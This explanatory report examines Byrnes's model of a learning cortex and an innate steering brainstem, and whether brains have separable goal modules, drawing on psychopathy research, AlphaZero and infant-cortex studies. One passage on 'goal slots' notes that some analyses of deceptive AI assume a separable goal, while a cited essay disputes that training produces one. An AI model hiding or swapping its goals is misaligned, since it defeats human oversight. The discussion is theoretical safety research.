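# Learning and Steering Subsystems in the Brain: Does the Human Brain Have a Separate Goal Module?

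## Knowing, caring and the idea of a goal module

The human brain holds knowledge about the world and also moves people toward some things and away from others. Neuroscientists and AI safety researchers both ask whether separate parts of the brain do these two jobs. AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and its researchers are interested because people who reason about future AI often use the human mind as their example. One of these researchers, Steven Byrnes, divides the brain into a large part that learns everything within a lifetime and a small innate part that supplies rewards and reflexes. Whether this division separates what people know from what they care about depends on what "know", "care" and "goal" mean, so this report discusses those words before the anatomy.

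### Knowing without caring

In 2005 the neuroscientist James Fallon was using brain scans of his healthy relatives as controls in Alzheimer's research and, for a separate project, reviewing scans of murderers. He found that one of the family scans looked like a murderer's and that it was his own. He then asked the people around him what he was like. In *Life as a Nonviolent Psychopath*, an interview in *The Atlantic*, Fallon says his wife, mother and sister told him that they gave him love and he did not give it back. He does not dispute that he owes them more. He can tell what a good husband or brother would do in a given situation, "but my gut instinct is to do something selfish", so he stops himself and follows a rule of doing the decent thing. His family know that he doesn't really mean it, but they like it anyway. Fallon describes the effort as a game he plays with himself.

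The label "psychopath" should not carry much weight here, because it rests on a scan and the opinions of friends and colleagues, and Fallon himself says that imaging cannot tell whether someone is a psychopath. He also says that the complaint bothered him, so he is not wholly indifferent. But his case is clear enough to help define "knowing" and "caring". Knowing what fairness requires means representing it correctly, so that one can give the right answer when asked and predict how others will react to unfair treatment. Caring about fairness means letting it influence one's choices for its own sake, even when one gains nothing else by it. Fallon cares about winning his game, and he treats his family fairly in order to win.

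A test of caring therefore has to remove the other gains, and two economic games roughly do this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of some money and the other can reject it, which leaves both with nothing. In the dictator game, the other player cannot reject the split. Rosenberger, Pfabigan and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness norm violations in anti-social psychopathic offenders in a repeated trust game*, review experiments in which offenders high in psychopathy played both games. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive rule-breaking. These men rejected unfair offers at least as often as other people did. They proposed fair splits when the partner could reject them, but kept most of the money when the partner could not.

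That pattern may be too neat. In their own experiment, Rosenberger and colleagues had 25 violent offenders and 23 non-offenders play a trust game of 20 rounds, in which an investor sends money, the experimenter triples it and the participant decides how much to send back. The offenders evened out the profits in 12.6% of rounds, and the non-offenders in about 22%. The researchers had expected the callous and manipulative side of psychopathy to predict the unfairness, but the impulsive, antisocial side predicted it instead, which could reflect poor self-control as easily as a lack of concern. Kuper-Smith, Voulgaris and colleagues (2024), in *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, found no link between psychopathy and generosity among 35 prisoners in Hamburg. Only five of them scored high on psychopathy and the money was imaginary, so this result is also inconclusive.

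In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) tested whether moral knowledge is intact in psychopaths. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups were more willing to accept harm done at a distance, such as by flipping a switch, than harm done with their own hands, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The title states their conclusion. However, the psychopathic group was small, and the researchers asked participants whether they would do the act, which is not quite the same as asking whether it was right or wrong.

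The philosopher Sinnott-Armstrong takes the other side in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*. He and his collaborators gave prisoners a task that measures, in under a second, whether a word like "murder" triggers a negative response. It did in prisoners low in psychopathy, but the response was weak or absent in those high in psychopathy, who still responded negatively to unpleasant things with no moral content. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them. The finding can also be read as a deficit in caring, since on the definitions above, being able to state a rule counts as knowing it. If the negative response counted as part of knowing, knowing without caring would be impossible by definition, and we would still need to find out which part of the brain produces the response. Psychopaths may also have a simpler gap in knowledge. *Beyond Trolleyology*,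 a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a study of American online workers which suggests that psychopathy affects both what people think society accepts and what they accept themselves.

Brain injury separates knowing from caring more clearly, because the same person can be compared before and after. The patient EVR was a comptroller in a home-building firm and, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. Surgery for a tumour left damage on the lower and inner surfaces of both frontal lobes. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* reports that he still performed normally on cognitive tests, but lost his social tact, went bankrupt, and was abandoned by his wife and friends. He had lived by social norms for most of his life, so he had probably understood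 them. However, his injury was in the cortex, which Byrnes counts among the parts of the brain that learn. Damage to a part that learns can therefore disconnect what a person knows from how they act, so the disconnection alone does not show where goals come from.

### Reward and value in a chess program

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error guided by a score, has more precise terms for these ideas. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This rule is its reward function, which scores what happens and so determines what learning strengthens. The program also needs a world model, a store of knowledge it uses to predict what is true now and what would follow from an action. In chess, that means the position of the pieces and how the board would look if the bishop took the knight. A planner uses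 the world model to try out lines of play before the program commits to a move.

The planner can rarely search to the end of the game, and the reward function gives no score before then. The program therefore needs a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero works this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which estimates the expected final outcome. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose that from some position the program would win seven games in ten, draw two and lose one. The correct value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.6, but the reward in that position is zero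 because the game isn't over.

The network starts with random parameters, so at first its values are worthless. The program plays against itself, the scoring rule delivers *z* at the end of each game, and training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the outcome. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities toward **π**, the probabilities the planner assigns to moves after searching, and the last term keeps the parameters small. Suppose the network overrates queens and assigns 0.6 to a position from which the program then loses. The squared error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, and the adjustment lowers the value of that position and similar ones without changing the reward function.

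People often confuse reward with value, and the rest of the inquiry depends on distinguishing them. Programmers write the reward function, which stays fixed, while the system learns the value function from experience and can get it wrong. The value function also covers things the reward function doesn't cover, such as a weak pawn or an exposed king in chess. In a person, the sweetness of sugar would belong to reward, and the appeal of a familiar bakery's sign to value.

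If someone reversed the reward signs in a fully trained AlphaZero, so that a loss scored +1, the program would still play strong chess in the middle of a game, because its values and move probabilities come from the old training. The change would have an immediate effect only where the search reaches checkmate and applies the new score. Elsewhere, the values would take many more games of training to adjust. The program learns from reward but chooses most of its moves using the values it has already learned. Something similar happens in people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. When the choice that earns a reward changes partway through a task, these patients have trouble adapting. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* notes that they have this trouble even though they understand the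 rules.

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess, so the part of its world model that predicts the next position was not learned. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which was not given those rules. MuZero encodes the board as an internal state, predicts how each candidate move would change that state, and predicts a reward, a value and a policy at every step. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play. Training requires only that these three predictions be accurate, so the internal state does not have to record the actual board. MuZero's knowledge of chess is therefore shaped by what matters for winning. This shows that a world model can have an objective built into it from the start, and need not be a neutral store of knowledge used by a separate part of the system.

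### Goal modules and goal slots

A goal module is a part of a system that holds what the system pursues, separate from the part that holds what it knows. A goal slot is a goal module whose contents could be swapped so that all the system's competence would immediately serve the new goal. The term "goal slot" comes from the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, who noted that some analyses of deceptive AI are written as though a model had a goal slot cleanly separable from its "goal-achieving engine". *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay that quotes him, disputes that training would produce a goal slot.

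Older chess programs come fairly close to having a separate goal module. The 2016 version of Stockfish, which Silver and colleagues used as AlphaZero's opponent, rated a position by adding up weighted features that people had designed, such as material, king safety and pawn structure. A separate search procedure then looked for the line with the best rating. A programmer could change the weights and have the same search use the new rating that day. But some of the search's shortcuts depend on passing being worse than moving, or on the known value of captured pieces, and these would misfire if the new goal were to lose.

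Stockfish's ratings may also not be goals. A high weight on king safety makes the program favor positions where its king is safe, but the weight is equally knowledge about what wins games. Any value function is hard to classify as knowing or caring, because it uses the same number to predict reward and to rank options.

The separation is even weaker in AlphaZero. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes one network whose single set of trained parameters computes two outputs from the same position, a "value head" and a "policy head". Only the rule that scores finished games is clearly separate. AlphaZero has a goal module if that rule counts as one, but the reversed signs showed that the rule is not a goal slot.

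### The parts of the brain that matter

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and perception, language and deliberate planning depend on it. The insula, a patch of cortex in the fold between the frontal and temporal lobes, processes taste and signals from inside the body. The striatum lies beneath the cortex, receives input from most of it, and helps select actions and learn from their results. The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, learns which sights and sounds predict danger or reward. The hypothalamus is a very small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature, hormones and sexual behaviour. Below it, the brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes. Most of the dopamine neurons relevant here are at the top of the brainstem and send long fibres to the striatum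 and cortex. Many of them fire in a burst when a reward exceeds what the brain had predicted and go quiet when it falls short, much like the difference between *z* and *v* in the chess program.

### The dispute

Some people cite humans as proof that one integrated mind can understand a value without caring about it. A person can understand fairness thoroughly and be unmoved by it, they argue, so a single trained network could understand human values just as thoroughly and pursue something else. Others reply that the brain is not integrated in the relevant way, because evolution gave it a separate source of goals. A network that training shapes as a whole has no counterpart to that source, they argue, so the human example does not apply to it.

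How much brains differ from trained networks depends partly on which part of AlphaZero the innate part of the brain resembles. If the hypothalamus and brainstem only score outcomes, like the rule that scores finished games, then the brain has a separate reward function, but so does AlphaZero, and the difference is smaller. The difference is real if they also direct choices from moment to moment in a way that no part of AlphaZero does.

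## What the learning and steering model claims

In Byrnes's model, the innate part of the brain both scores outcomes and triggers actions directly. Byrnes draws its boundary by asking which parts of the brain start out useless, rather than by looking for goals or scores.

### Where the line runs

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Steven Byrnes (2022) says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs initially help the animal survive and reproduce no more than random outputs would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network that starts with random connection strengths fits this definition. So does a blank flash drive, which holds nothing useful until someone writes to it. Byrnes's example for neuroscientists is the hippocampus, a curled structure inside the temporal lobe that stores memories of events. Being able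 to recall events is very useful, but a newborn has none to recall. He thinks the whole cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum (the densely folded structure at the back of the brain) are memory systems in this broad sense, some of them very sophisticated.

Together these parts form the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes estimates that it takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, with about 80% in the cortex and striatum and about 10% in the cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks are active and useful from birth. In the first version of his post, he put the learning share at 96%. That figure included the thalamus, which passes signals to and from the cortex, and the pallidum, which lies beside the striatum. He removed both in July 2024 because the thalamus does other things besides helping the cortex learn and parts of the pallidum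 look like an extension of the brainstem. He expects a few more small exceptions.

The division between the learning and steering subsystems differs from the more familiar divisions between old and new parts of the brain and between emotion and reason. Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. Most of the amygdala, which popular accounts treat as the brain's fear center, belongs to the learning subsystem, while the steering subsystem includes circuits unrelated to emotion, such as those that aim the eyes.

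Byrnes often writes as if "from scratch" meant "useless at birth", but he admits that this is a simplification. A foetus can already learn from sounds, its own movements and perhaps waves of spontaneous activity in the retina. Evidence that a newborn uses its cortex for something useful would therefore not necessarily refute the hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis harder to test.

One reader who commented on the post doubted that learning from scratch applies to brains at all, and asked when exactly a brain is supposed to be in its starting state. A programmer gives a network random weights at a definite moment and then trains it, but a brain has no such moment, because cells migrate, connections form and die back, and the senses start working in overlapping stages. Byrnes replied with a different test, which is whether code that did the same useful computations as the cortex, for the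 same reasons, could look like an algorithm that learns from scratch. The reader found this acceptable. It answers the objection, but it turns a claim about how brains develop into a claim about what kind of algorithm they run, which an experimenter can't check directly by looking at a newborn animal.

### What can still be innate

Even in a part of the brain that learns from scratch, genes can specify the rules for changing connections and for turning inputs into outputs, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns at each age. Such a part is therefore not a blank slate. Byrnes says that the cortex could contain 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still meet his definition of learning from scratch, although he doesn't think the cortex is like that.

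Image-recognition software shows the difference between an innate bias and innate knowledge. A convolutional network is wired to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels and to process a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. This strong built-in assumption about images greatly speeds up learning, but before training, when its weights are random, the network can't tell a cat from a bus. People who insist that evolution must have prepared the cortex for the world may therefore disagree with Byrnes less than they think, if they mean this sort of preparation.

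The model also doesn't favour nurture over nature. The Steering Subsystem consists of innate circuitry, and learning can produce behaviour that anyone would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can rate a song but has no instructions for singing one. Another part of its brain could learn to sing by trial and error, and every bird of that species would end up singing much the same song.

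He made this bird up, though real songbirds come close. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes them in a 2025 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Certain dopamine neurons in a young bird respond to how close each note is to its target, and the bird practises thousands of times. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so it stops adjusting the song. But the target is a memory of an older tutor's song, so the standard itself is partly learned, which makes the real bird a less clear example than the invented one.

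Byrnes takes the most care to distinguish plasticity, the general term for lasting change in the brain, from learning from scratch. His division depends on this distinction because the Steering Subsystem is plastic too. He argues that nearly every algorithm has some quantities that change. A video game keeps track of the player's health and inventory, but nobody would say that the game is learning. One circuit in the hypothalamus grows stronger each time an animal wins a fight, making the animal more aggressive, so the connection is in effect a tally of wins. (Byrnes's table lists a rat here, but the experiment he cites used mice.) Another circuit, in rats, permanently raises the appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages.

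He suggests two ways to tell such a tally from a learning algorithm. A learning algorithm may adjust thousands or millions of quantities, while the tally may be a single number. A larger learning algorithm would also probably perform better after training, whereas it makes no sense to scale up a tally of fights.

Byrnes allows that a grey area could exist but says that every actual case he has met falls clearly on one side. His third example seems less clear. The superior colliculus, a structure at the top of the brainstem, holds maps of what the animal sees, what it hears and where its eyes can turn, and keeps the three aligned. When an animal wears prism glasses that shift its view, the maps correct themselves. Byrnes guesses that this might take only eight adjustable numbers, a horizontal and a vertical shift and stretch for each of two maps that must match the third, though he says he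 doesn't know the details. If the correction turned out to work point by point, with thousands of separate adjustments, the brainstem would contain something much more like a learning algorithm. Evidence of plasticity in the Steering Subsystem therefore counts against the model only if the plasticity is large-scale.

### Why genes cannot attach an instinct to a concept

The division matters for motivation because of an argument about wiring. Suppose dreading debt had always been an advantage. The simplest way to build in that dread would be a nerve fibre from the neurons that represent debt to a circuit that produces dread. Genes could specify such a fibre only if both ends were in predictable places. The dread circuit could be in a predictable place, since the hypothalamus and brainstem develop to much the same plan in everyone.

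But if the cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify where the fibre should start, because the concept of debt forms during a person's life, after the genome is fixed. Which neurons represent it depends on that person's experience and on small accidents of wiring. The neurons that represent debt in one person may represent something quite different in another, and some people never acquire the concept.

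Byrnes applies the argument to the idea of having many biological descendants, which natural selection would seem most likely to favour. Genes can't make this idea attractive in itself, because nothing in the genome indicates which neurons will represent it, and not everybody has the idea. People have other desires, such as sexual ones, that have usually led to descendants.

The argument still allows genes to connect instincts to what a person perceives or learns in several ways. Genes could connect an instinct to visual cortex as a whole, because learned visual patterns end up mostly in the regions that receive visual input, but they couldn't pick out the neurons for one learned category within it. They can also connect an instinct to a sense organ, as when taste receptors for sugar feed into circuits that produce reward. And they can build indirect routes, in which the Steering Subsystem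 sends out a signal and learned circuits come to predict it from whatever the person is thinking about. Byrnes calls these circuits Thought Assessors, and in his model they are how a learned concept such as debt comes to matter to someone.

The wiring argument also depends entirely on the premise that the cortex learns from scratch, so it can't be used to show that the premise is true. If evolution had reserved particular neurons in the cortex for faces or snakes, those neurons would be in a predictable place and genes could wire an instinct to them. The argument does predict that wherever an animal has an innate reaction to something it perceives, there should be a detector for that thing outside the Learning Subsystem.

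### Two visual systems

A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird diving at it. The mouse can't safely learn this from experience, since a single mistake may kill it. It needs an innate detector for expanding dark shapes connected to an innate circuit for running away.

Visual cortex would be a poor place for the detector. It receives the right information and may well develop neurons through learning that respond to expanding dark shapes, but it may not, and any such neurons will differ from mouse to mouse. The mouse has a second visual system in the superior colliculus, where genes can specify the detector in advance, and a connection runs from there straight to the brainstem circuit for running away. Visual cortex builds a much richer account of the same scene and might learn, for example, that the shadow over the cage at noon is a keeper's hand.

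Other senses are also processed in two places. Taste signals go to a region of the cortex and to a cluster of cells in the lower brainstem. Smell signals reach the cortex and the amygdala, and Byrnes thinks an obscure separate pathway carries some of them directly to the Steering Subsystem. He says he would include two sensory systems if he were designing a mind himself, because a single system couldn't easily learn categories that nobody anticipated and also keep its categories in a known place. He disagrees with David Linden's book *The Accidental Mind*, which cites the two systems as an example of clumsy design, a redundancy left behind because evolution can't plan ahead.

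The second system can also help to teach the first. According to Marblestone in *Asterisk*, the superior colliculus quickly detects motion, faces and threats, and the Steering Subsystem can use these detections to build reward signals as well as to trigger reactions. A baby's innate face detector may be very crude, but it only has to keep the baby looking at faces while the cortex learns what they look like.

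### Business logic, squirrels and humans

Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to what programmers call "business logic", the code that carries out particular requirements of the outside world. Tax software, for instance, has to contain the rule that a certain kind of company files a certain form in a certain year. No general method would produce that rule, so somebody has to put it in, and the program ends up with a long list of largely unrelated rules. Byrnes thinks that every species' genome likewise has to contain hundreds of specific rules, such as making digestive enzymes when eating and running from expanding dark shapes overhead.

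The learning algorithms are much less specific to a species. Byrnes argues that even if a squirrel's cortex and a human's cortex learn in roughly the same way, the two animals become good at different things, mainly because their Steering Subsystems send different training signals. A squirrel's might deliver reward for burying nuts in autumn and a human's for gaining social status, though he says this example is oversimplified. He compares this to game-playing programs, where one algorithm can master chess or Go depending on the reward and data it receives. Rewards can't explain the whole difference, because a squirrel with human rewards would still have a much smaller cortex than a human's. Byrnes agrees that large-scale wiring is innate and that a large Learning Subsystem is necessary for flexible intelligence.

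The Steering Subsystem also supplies more than reward, unlike AlphaZero's scoring rule. It sends other signals that set how quickly parts of the cortex learn at a given moment, and it runs some behaviours on its own, such as the mouse's escape.

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the series that contains the post, Byrnes also makes the larger claim that every human desire, including the desire for compassion or justice, comes directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. A person could accept the division between the two subsystems, and accept that the cortex learns from scratch, and still doubt this. One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might arise from the way the cortex is organised, perhaps as a reward for reducing its own prediction errors, with no special contribution from the brainstem. Byrnes answered that signals from the cortex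 certainly feed into the calculation of reward. He added that when the connection between the two is the important part, it is a little arbitrary which end gets the credit, though in the examples he had seen it made more sense to credit the brainstem and hypothalamus. That answer is reasonable, but it means that the claim "all rewards come from the Steering Subsystem" is partly a choice about where to assign credit.

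### Where the model comes from

The idea that the brain keeps its learning methods separate from what it is learning to do is older than Byrnes's series. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, approached it through cost functions, which are measures of error that training reduces, like the formula for AlphaZero. They proposed that the brain minimises many cost functions, which differ between regions and change as a child develops, and that it does so within specialised structures that evolution provided. For instance, a region that recognises faces might train first on a crude rule, such as two dots above a line, and then on signals related to social reward.

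They also gave an evolutionary reason for the separation. When engineers want a neural network to do something new, they usually keep the learning algorithm and write a new cost function. If the brain has the same arrangement, one improvement to the cortex's algorithm benefits every region that uses it, and a change to one region's cost function can improve that region without disturbing the others. Evolution could therefore make progress faster than if the algorithm and cost functions were not separate.

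Marblestone and colleagues left open where in the brain the separation lies. They considered that some small circuits in the cortex might compute the cost functions for other parts of the cortex, or that different parts of a single neuron might handle the two jobs. Byrnes, however, commits to an anatomical answer. Evidence that cortical circuits compute innate cost functions for each other would be consistent with the 2016 proposal but would count against his version.

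Other researchers had worked out how a simple innate signal could lead to complicated knowledge. Marblestone's essay describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a detector for one object setting another in motion. Hands are mostly what set objects in motion, so the detector gives the infant labelled examples for learning to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the infant, who also has an innate tendency to look at faces, can then use hands to learn which way someone is looking.

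Byrnes considers *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (Ellis and Solms, 2017) the book closest to his view, though it comes from a different tradition. It divides the brain into hard-wired and soft-wired parts and argues, on developmental and genetic grounds, that the neocortex (the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex) cannot have innate cognitive modules, even for language. Byrnes says that this boundary is similar to his, but judging from a review by Mall, *A hardwired neo-cortex* (2018), the two are not quite the same. In Mall's account, the innate part is the limbic system, the seat of the emotions, which guides the development of a flexible cortex. The limbic system as usually defined includes the amygdala and hippocampus, whereas Byrnes puts the hippocampus and most of the amygdala on the learning side. Ellis and Solms's boundary is therefore much closer to a division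 between emotion and thought.

Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020) take a related position from psychology in *Sinking In*, arguing that evolution has mostly shaped the periphery of human cognition and left its central processes alone. They think that if people learn to fear some things especially easily, it is because those things attract attention, not because the learning mechanism is specialised for them. This fits well with a model in which the brainstem directs attention and a general learner handles the learning, although they are not making a claim about the brainstem when they say "peripheral".

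Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, published his series in 2022 because he wanted to know how people could safely build an AI that learns as the brain does. He has revised it several times since, and it is now also a 225-page preprint. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* (2026), his announcement of the January revision, lists a rewritten discussion of plasticity and a fuller survey of who agrees with him. Marblestone's essay is the model's most prominent endorsement, but he calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and says that testing it properly might take very large brain-mapping projects. He also commented on drafts of the series, so he did not come to the idea as an outsider.

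Byrnes isn't sure how mainstream the model is. Neuroscientists rarely ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. One veteran of the field told him that everyone had enjoyed arguing about nature and nurture in the 1990s and then got tired of it. When Byrnes asked for an up-to-date reference on the evidence, the veteran suggested a 25-year-old book. Byrnes thinks many researchers who build computer models of brain circuits would probably agree with the hypothesis, and one of them, Randall O'Reilly, has explicitly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes concludes that the hypothesis is "not too far outside the mainstream", but that almost nobody follows up its consequences. If the cortex had to learn everything useful that it does, researchers should be asking what signal it learned each ability from and where that signal came from.

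Some researchers reject the hypothesis, or would if asked. Byrnes expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind contains many innate modules for particular problems, and from cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum. Another group compares evolution to pretraining, the long first stage in which an AI model acquires general abilities before engineers adapt it to a task. On that view, a newborn's cortex resembles a pretrained network and can do useful things before it learns anything from the baby's own experience.

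## Does the cortex start without useful content?

People can mean different things when they say a newborn's cortex comes prepared for the world. Some mean that it has innate structure, such as layers, long-range connections and maps that preserve the layout of the retina. Others mean that its neurons already fire in organised patterns. A much stronger claim is that the cortex sends out signals that help the baby before the baby has learned anything. Byrnes's model allows for innate structure and patterned activity, and only useful signals before learning would contradict it. Most of the evidence cited against the model concerns structure or activity.

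### What newborns do without the cortex

If the cortex starts out useless, the brainstem and hypothalamus must produce nearly everything useful that a newborn does. Byrnes quotes Morton and Johnson, who wrote in 1991 that evidence was accumulating that structures below the cortex mainly control newborns' perception and movement.

Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, make the case in much more detail. In adult mammals, neurons in the motor cortex fire before a movement, and stimulating them with an electric current causes movement. In 20-day-old rats, these neurons fire only after a limb has moved, which suggests that they sense the movement rather than cause it. At 25 days, stimulation produces only the simplest movements, such as extending the wrist, although the nerve fibres to the spinal cord have been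 in place for about three weeks. In kittens younger than 60 days, stimulation causes movement at only 5% of the sites tested, compared with about 67% in adults. The brainstem develops much earlier, and stimulating the superior colliculus of a two-day-old kitten moves its eyes, neck, limbs and whiskers.

Nobody can do these experiments on human babies, but strokes provide some evidence. A stroke in the cortex often paralyses an adult at once. A similar stroke around the time of birth causes no detectable movement problem at first, and the disability typically appears at least six months later. Blumberg and Adolph conclude that the human cortex starts to control movement at about three to six months. They acknowledge that magnetic stimulation of a newborn's motor cortex can produce movements, but argue that a working connection doesn't show that the baby uses it.

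Their conclusion undercuts many famous claims about newborns, because researchers infer what babies know from how they move. For instance, some psychologists believed that newborns must use visual cortex to tell apart lines tilted in different directions, but neurons that respond to tilt also exist in the superior colliculus and even in the retina. Other findings may not be real. Newborns reportedly imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but some laboratories can't reproduce this, and Byrnes points out that flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out their tongues.

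Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, reply that the same data fit a cortex whose influence is weak at birth and grows steadily. Brain scans of infants under six months show activity in all the major cortical networks, and they see no reason to think this activity starts to affect behaviour only later. They admit that their proposal goes well beyond the existing data, and say the same of Blumberg and Adolph's. Byrnes could accept a gradual increase, since a learning system's influence should grow as it learns, but not a useful influence at birth, however weak, that the baby had not learned.

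Neither side of this exchange addresses the possibility that a cortex full of innate knowledge would look as useless at birth as an empty one if it had no working connection to the muscles. Once that connection matured, the knowledge could give the baby new abilities it hadn't learned. Blumberg and Adolph therefore remove many apparent counterexamples to Byrnes's model, but they don't show that what the cortex does later comes from learning. To show that, researchers have to change what an animal experiences and see whether its cortex changes too.

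### Rewired ferrets and monkeys who never saw a face

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, studied ferrets in which surgery soon after birth had redirected fibres from the eye into the pathway that normally carries sound to auditory cortex. The Mind Hacks post *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how they tested what the ferrets perceived. They rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the ferrets to go left for a light shown to the normal side and right for a sound. When they then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left. If auditory cortex could only produce something like hearing, the animals should have gone right.

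The cortex itself also changed. In normal visual cortex, neurons that prefer edges at the same angle cluster together. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found such clusters in the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets. A patch of cortex evidently owes much of its function to its input, as one would expect from a general learner. But these ferrets grew up with the new wiring, so the experiments don't show what their auditory cortex contained at the start. It could have had innate content suited to sound that visual input later overwrote.

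Faces make a better test, because face recognition is the standard example of an innate module. Adult monkeys and humans have patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other things, in much the same places in every individual. For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques by hand without letting them see a face. The carers wore welders' masks and played with the monkeys several times a day, and the monkeys had toys and could hear and smell other monkeys. The researchers then scanned the three macaques, along with four normally raised monkeys, as they looked at pictures.

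By 200 days of age, all the normally raised monkeys had clear face patches. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face-selective responses, but the rest of their visual cortex looked normal. They had patches for bodies and scenes in the usual places, and their hand patches were if anything larger, averaging 311 voxels, compared with 202 in the normally raised monkeys. Hands were probably the body part that mattered most to them, since they saw their own hands and their carers' gloved hands every day.

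Three monkeys is a small sample, and Arcaro and colleagues claim only that experience is necessary for face patches to form or to last, so innate patches could have been lost through disuse. That seems less likely given how face patches develop in normally raised monkeys. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) scanned macaques from one month to two years of age and saw face patches emerge over the first year, although some organisation was present at one month.

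Arcaro's experiment supports the idea that the cortex learns about faces, but one result casts doubt on a signal that is supposed to guide that learning. The normal monkeys preferred to look at faces even before they had face patches, while the deprived monkeys did not, and the researchers conclude that looking at faces is not innate. Marblestone's account of how babies learn faces relies on a crude innate face detector in the brainstem. Such a detector might exist and fade without use, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

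### Categories in young infants and blind adults

Some human studies seem to suggest that the cortex does start with useful content. In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) scanned 65 infants aged 2.6 to 9.6 months while the infants watched films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. They found face-selective responses in the cortex. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* reports scene-selective responses in similar experiments with infants aged two to nine months, who can't yet move around by themselves.

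But these infants already had months of experience. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and even a baby who can't crawl has seen many rooms. Selectivity can also be hard to establish. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review of how the brain's maps develop, notes that some early responses to films of faces may reflect simple properties of the image and its motion. Infant macaques at first responded more to faces than to scenes, and only later more to faces than to objects.

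The largest of these studies tested even younger babies. O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned 130 awake infants at about two months and could use the data from 101 of them. The babies saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees and shopping carts, but no human faces. Pictures from the same category, such as two cats, produced more similar patterns of activity in the visual cortex on the underside of the brain than pictures from different categories, such as a cat and a tree, even after allowing for size, colour and shape. The activity also separated living from non-living things, and its correlation with that division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

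The babies may have learned these categories after birth. An image-recognition network matched their brain activity better after training than before, so experience can produce the sort of features seen in the scans. The researchers leave open whether two months is long enough for this learning, since babies of that age have blurry sight and poor colour vision, and they suggest that some readiness to distinguish categories may be innate. But even an innate category in visual cortex would be useful output only if something used it, and babies' looking behaviour doesn't reveal a distinction between living and non-living things until about ten months.

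People blind from birth provide a different test because they have never seen a face. In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, congenitally blind people felt 3D-printed faces and other objects in a scanner, and the usual face region responded more strongly to the faces. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) trained congenitally blind adults to recognise faces from sounds that encoded their shapes. The same region responded more strongly to the trained faces than to other categories the participants had learned by sound.

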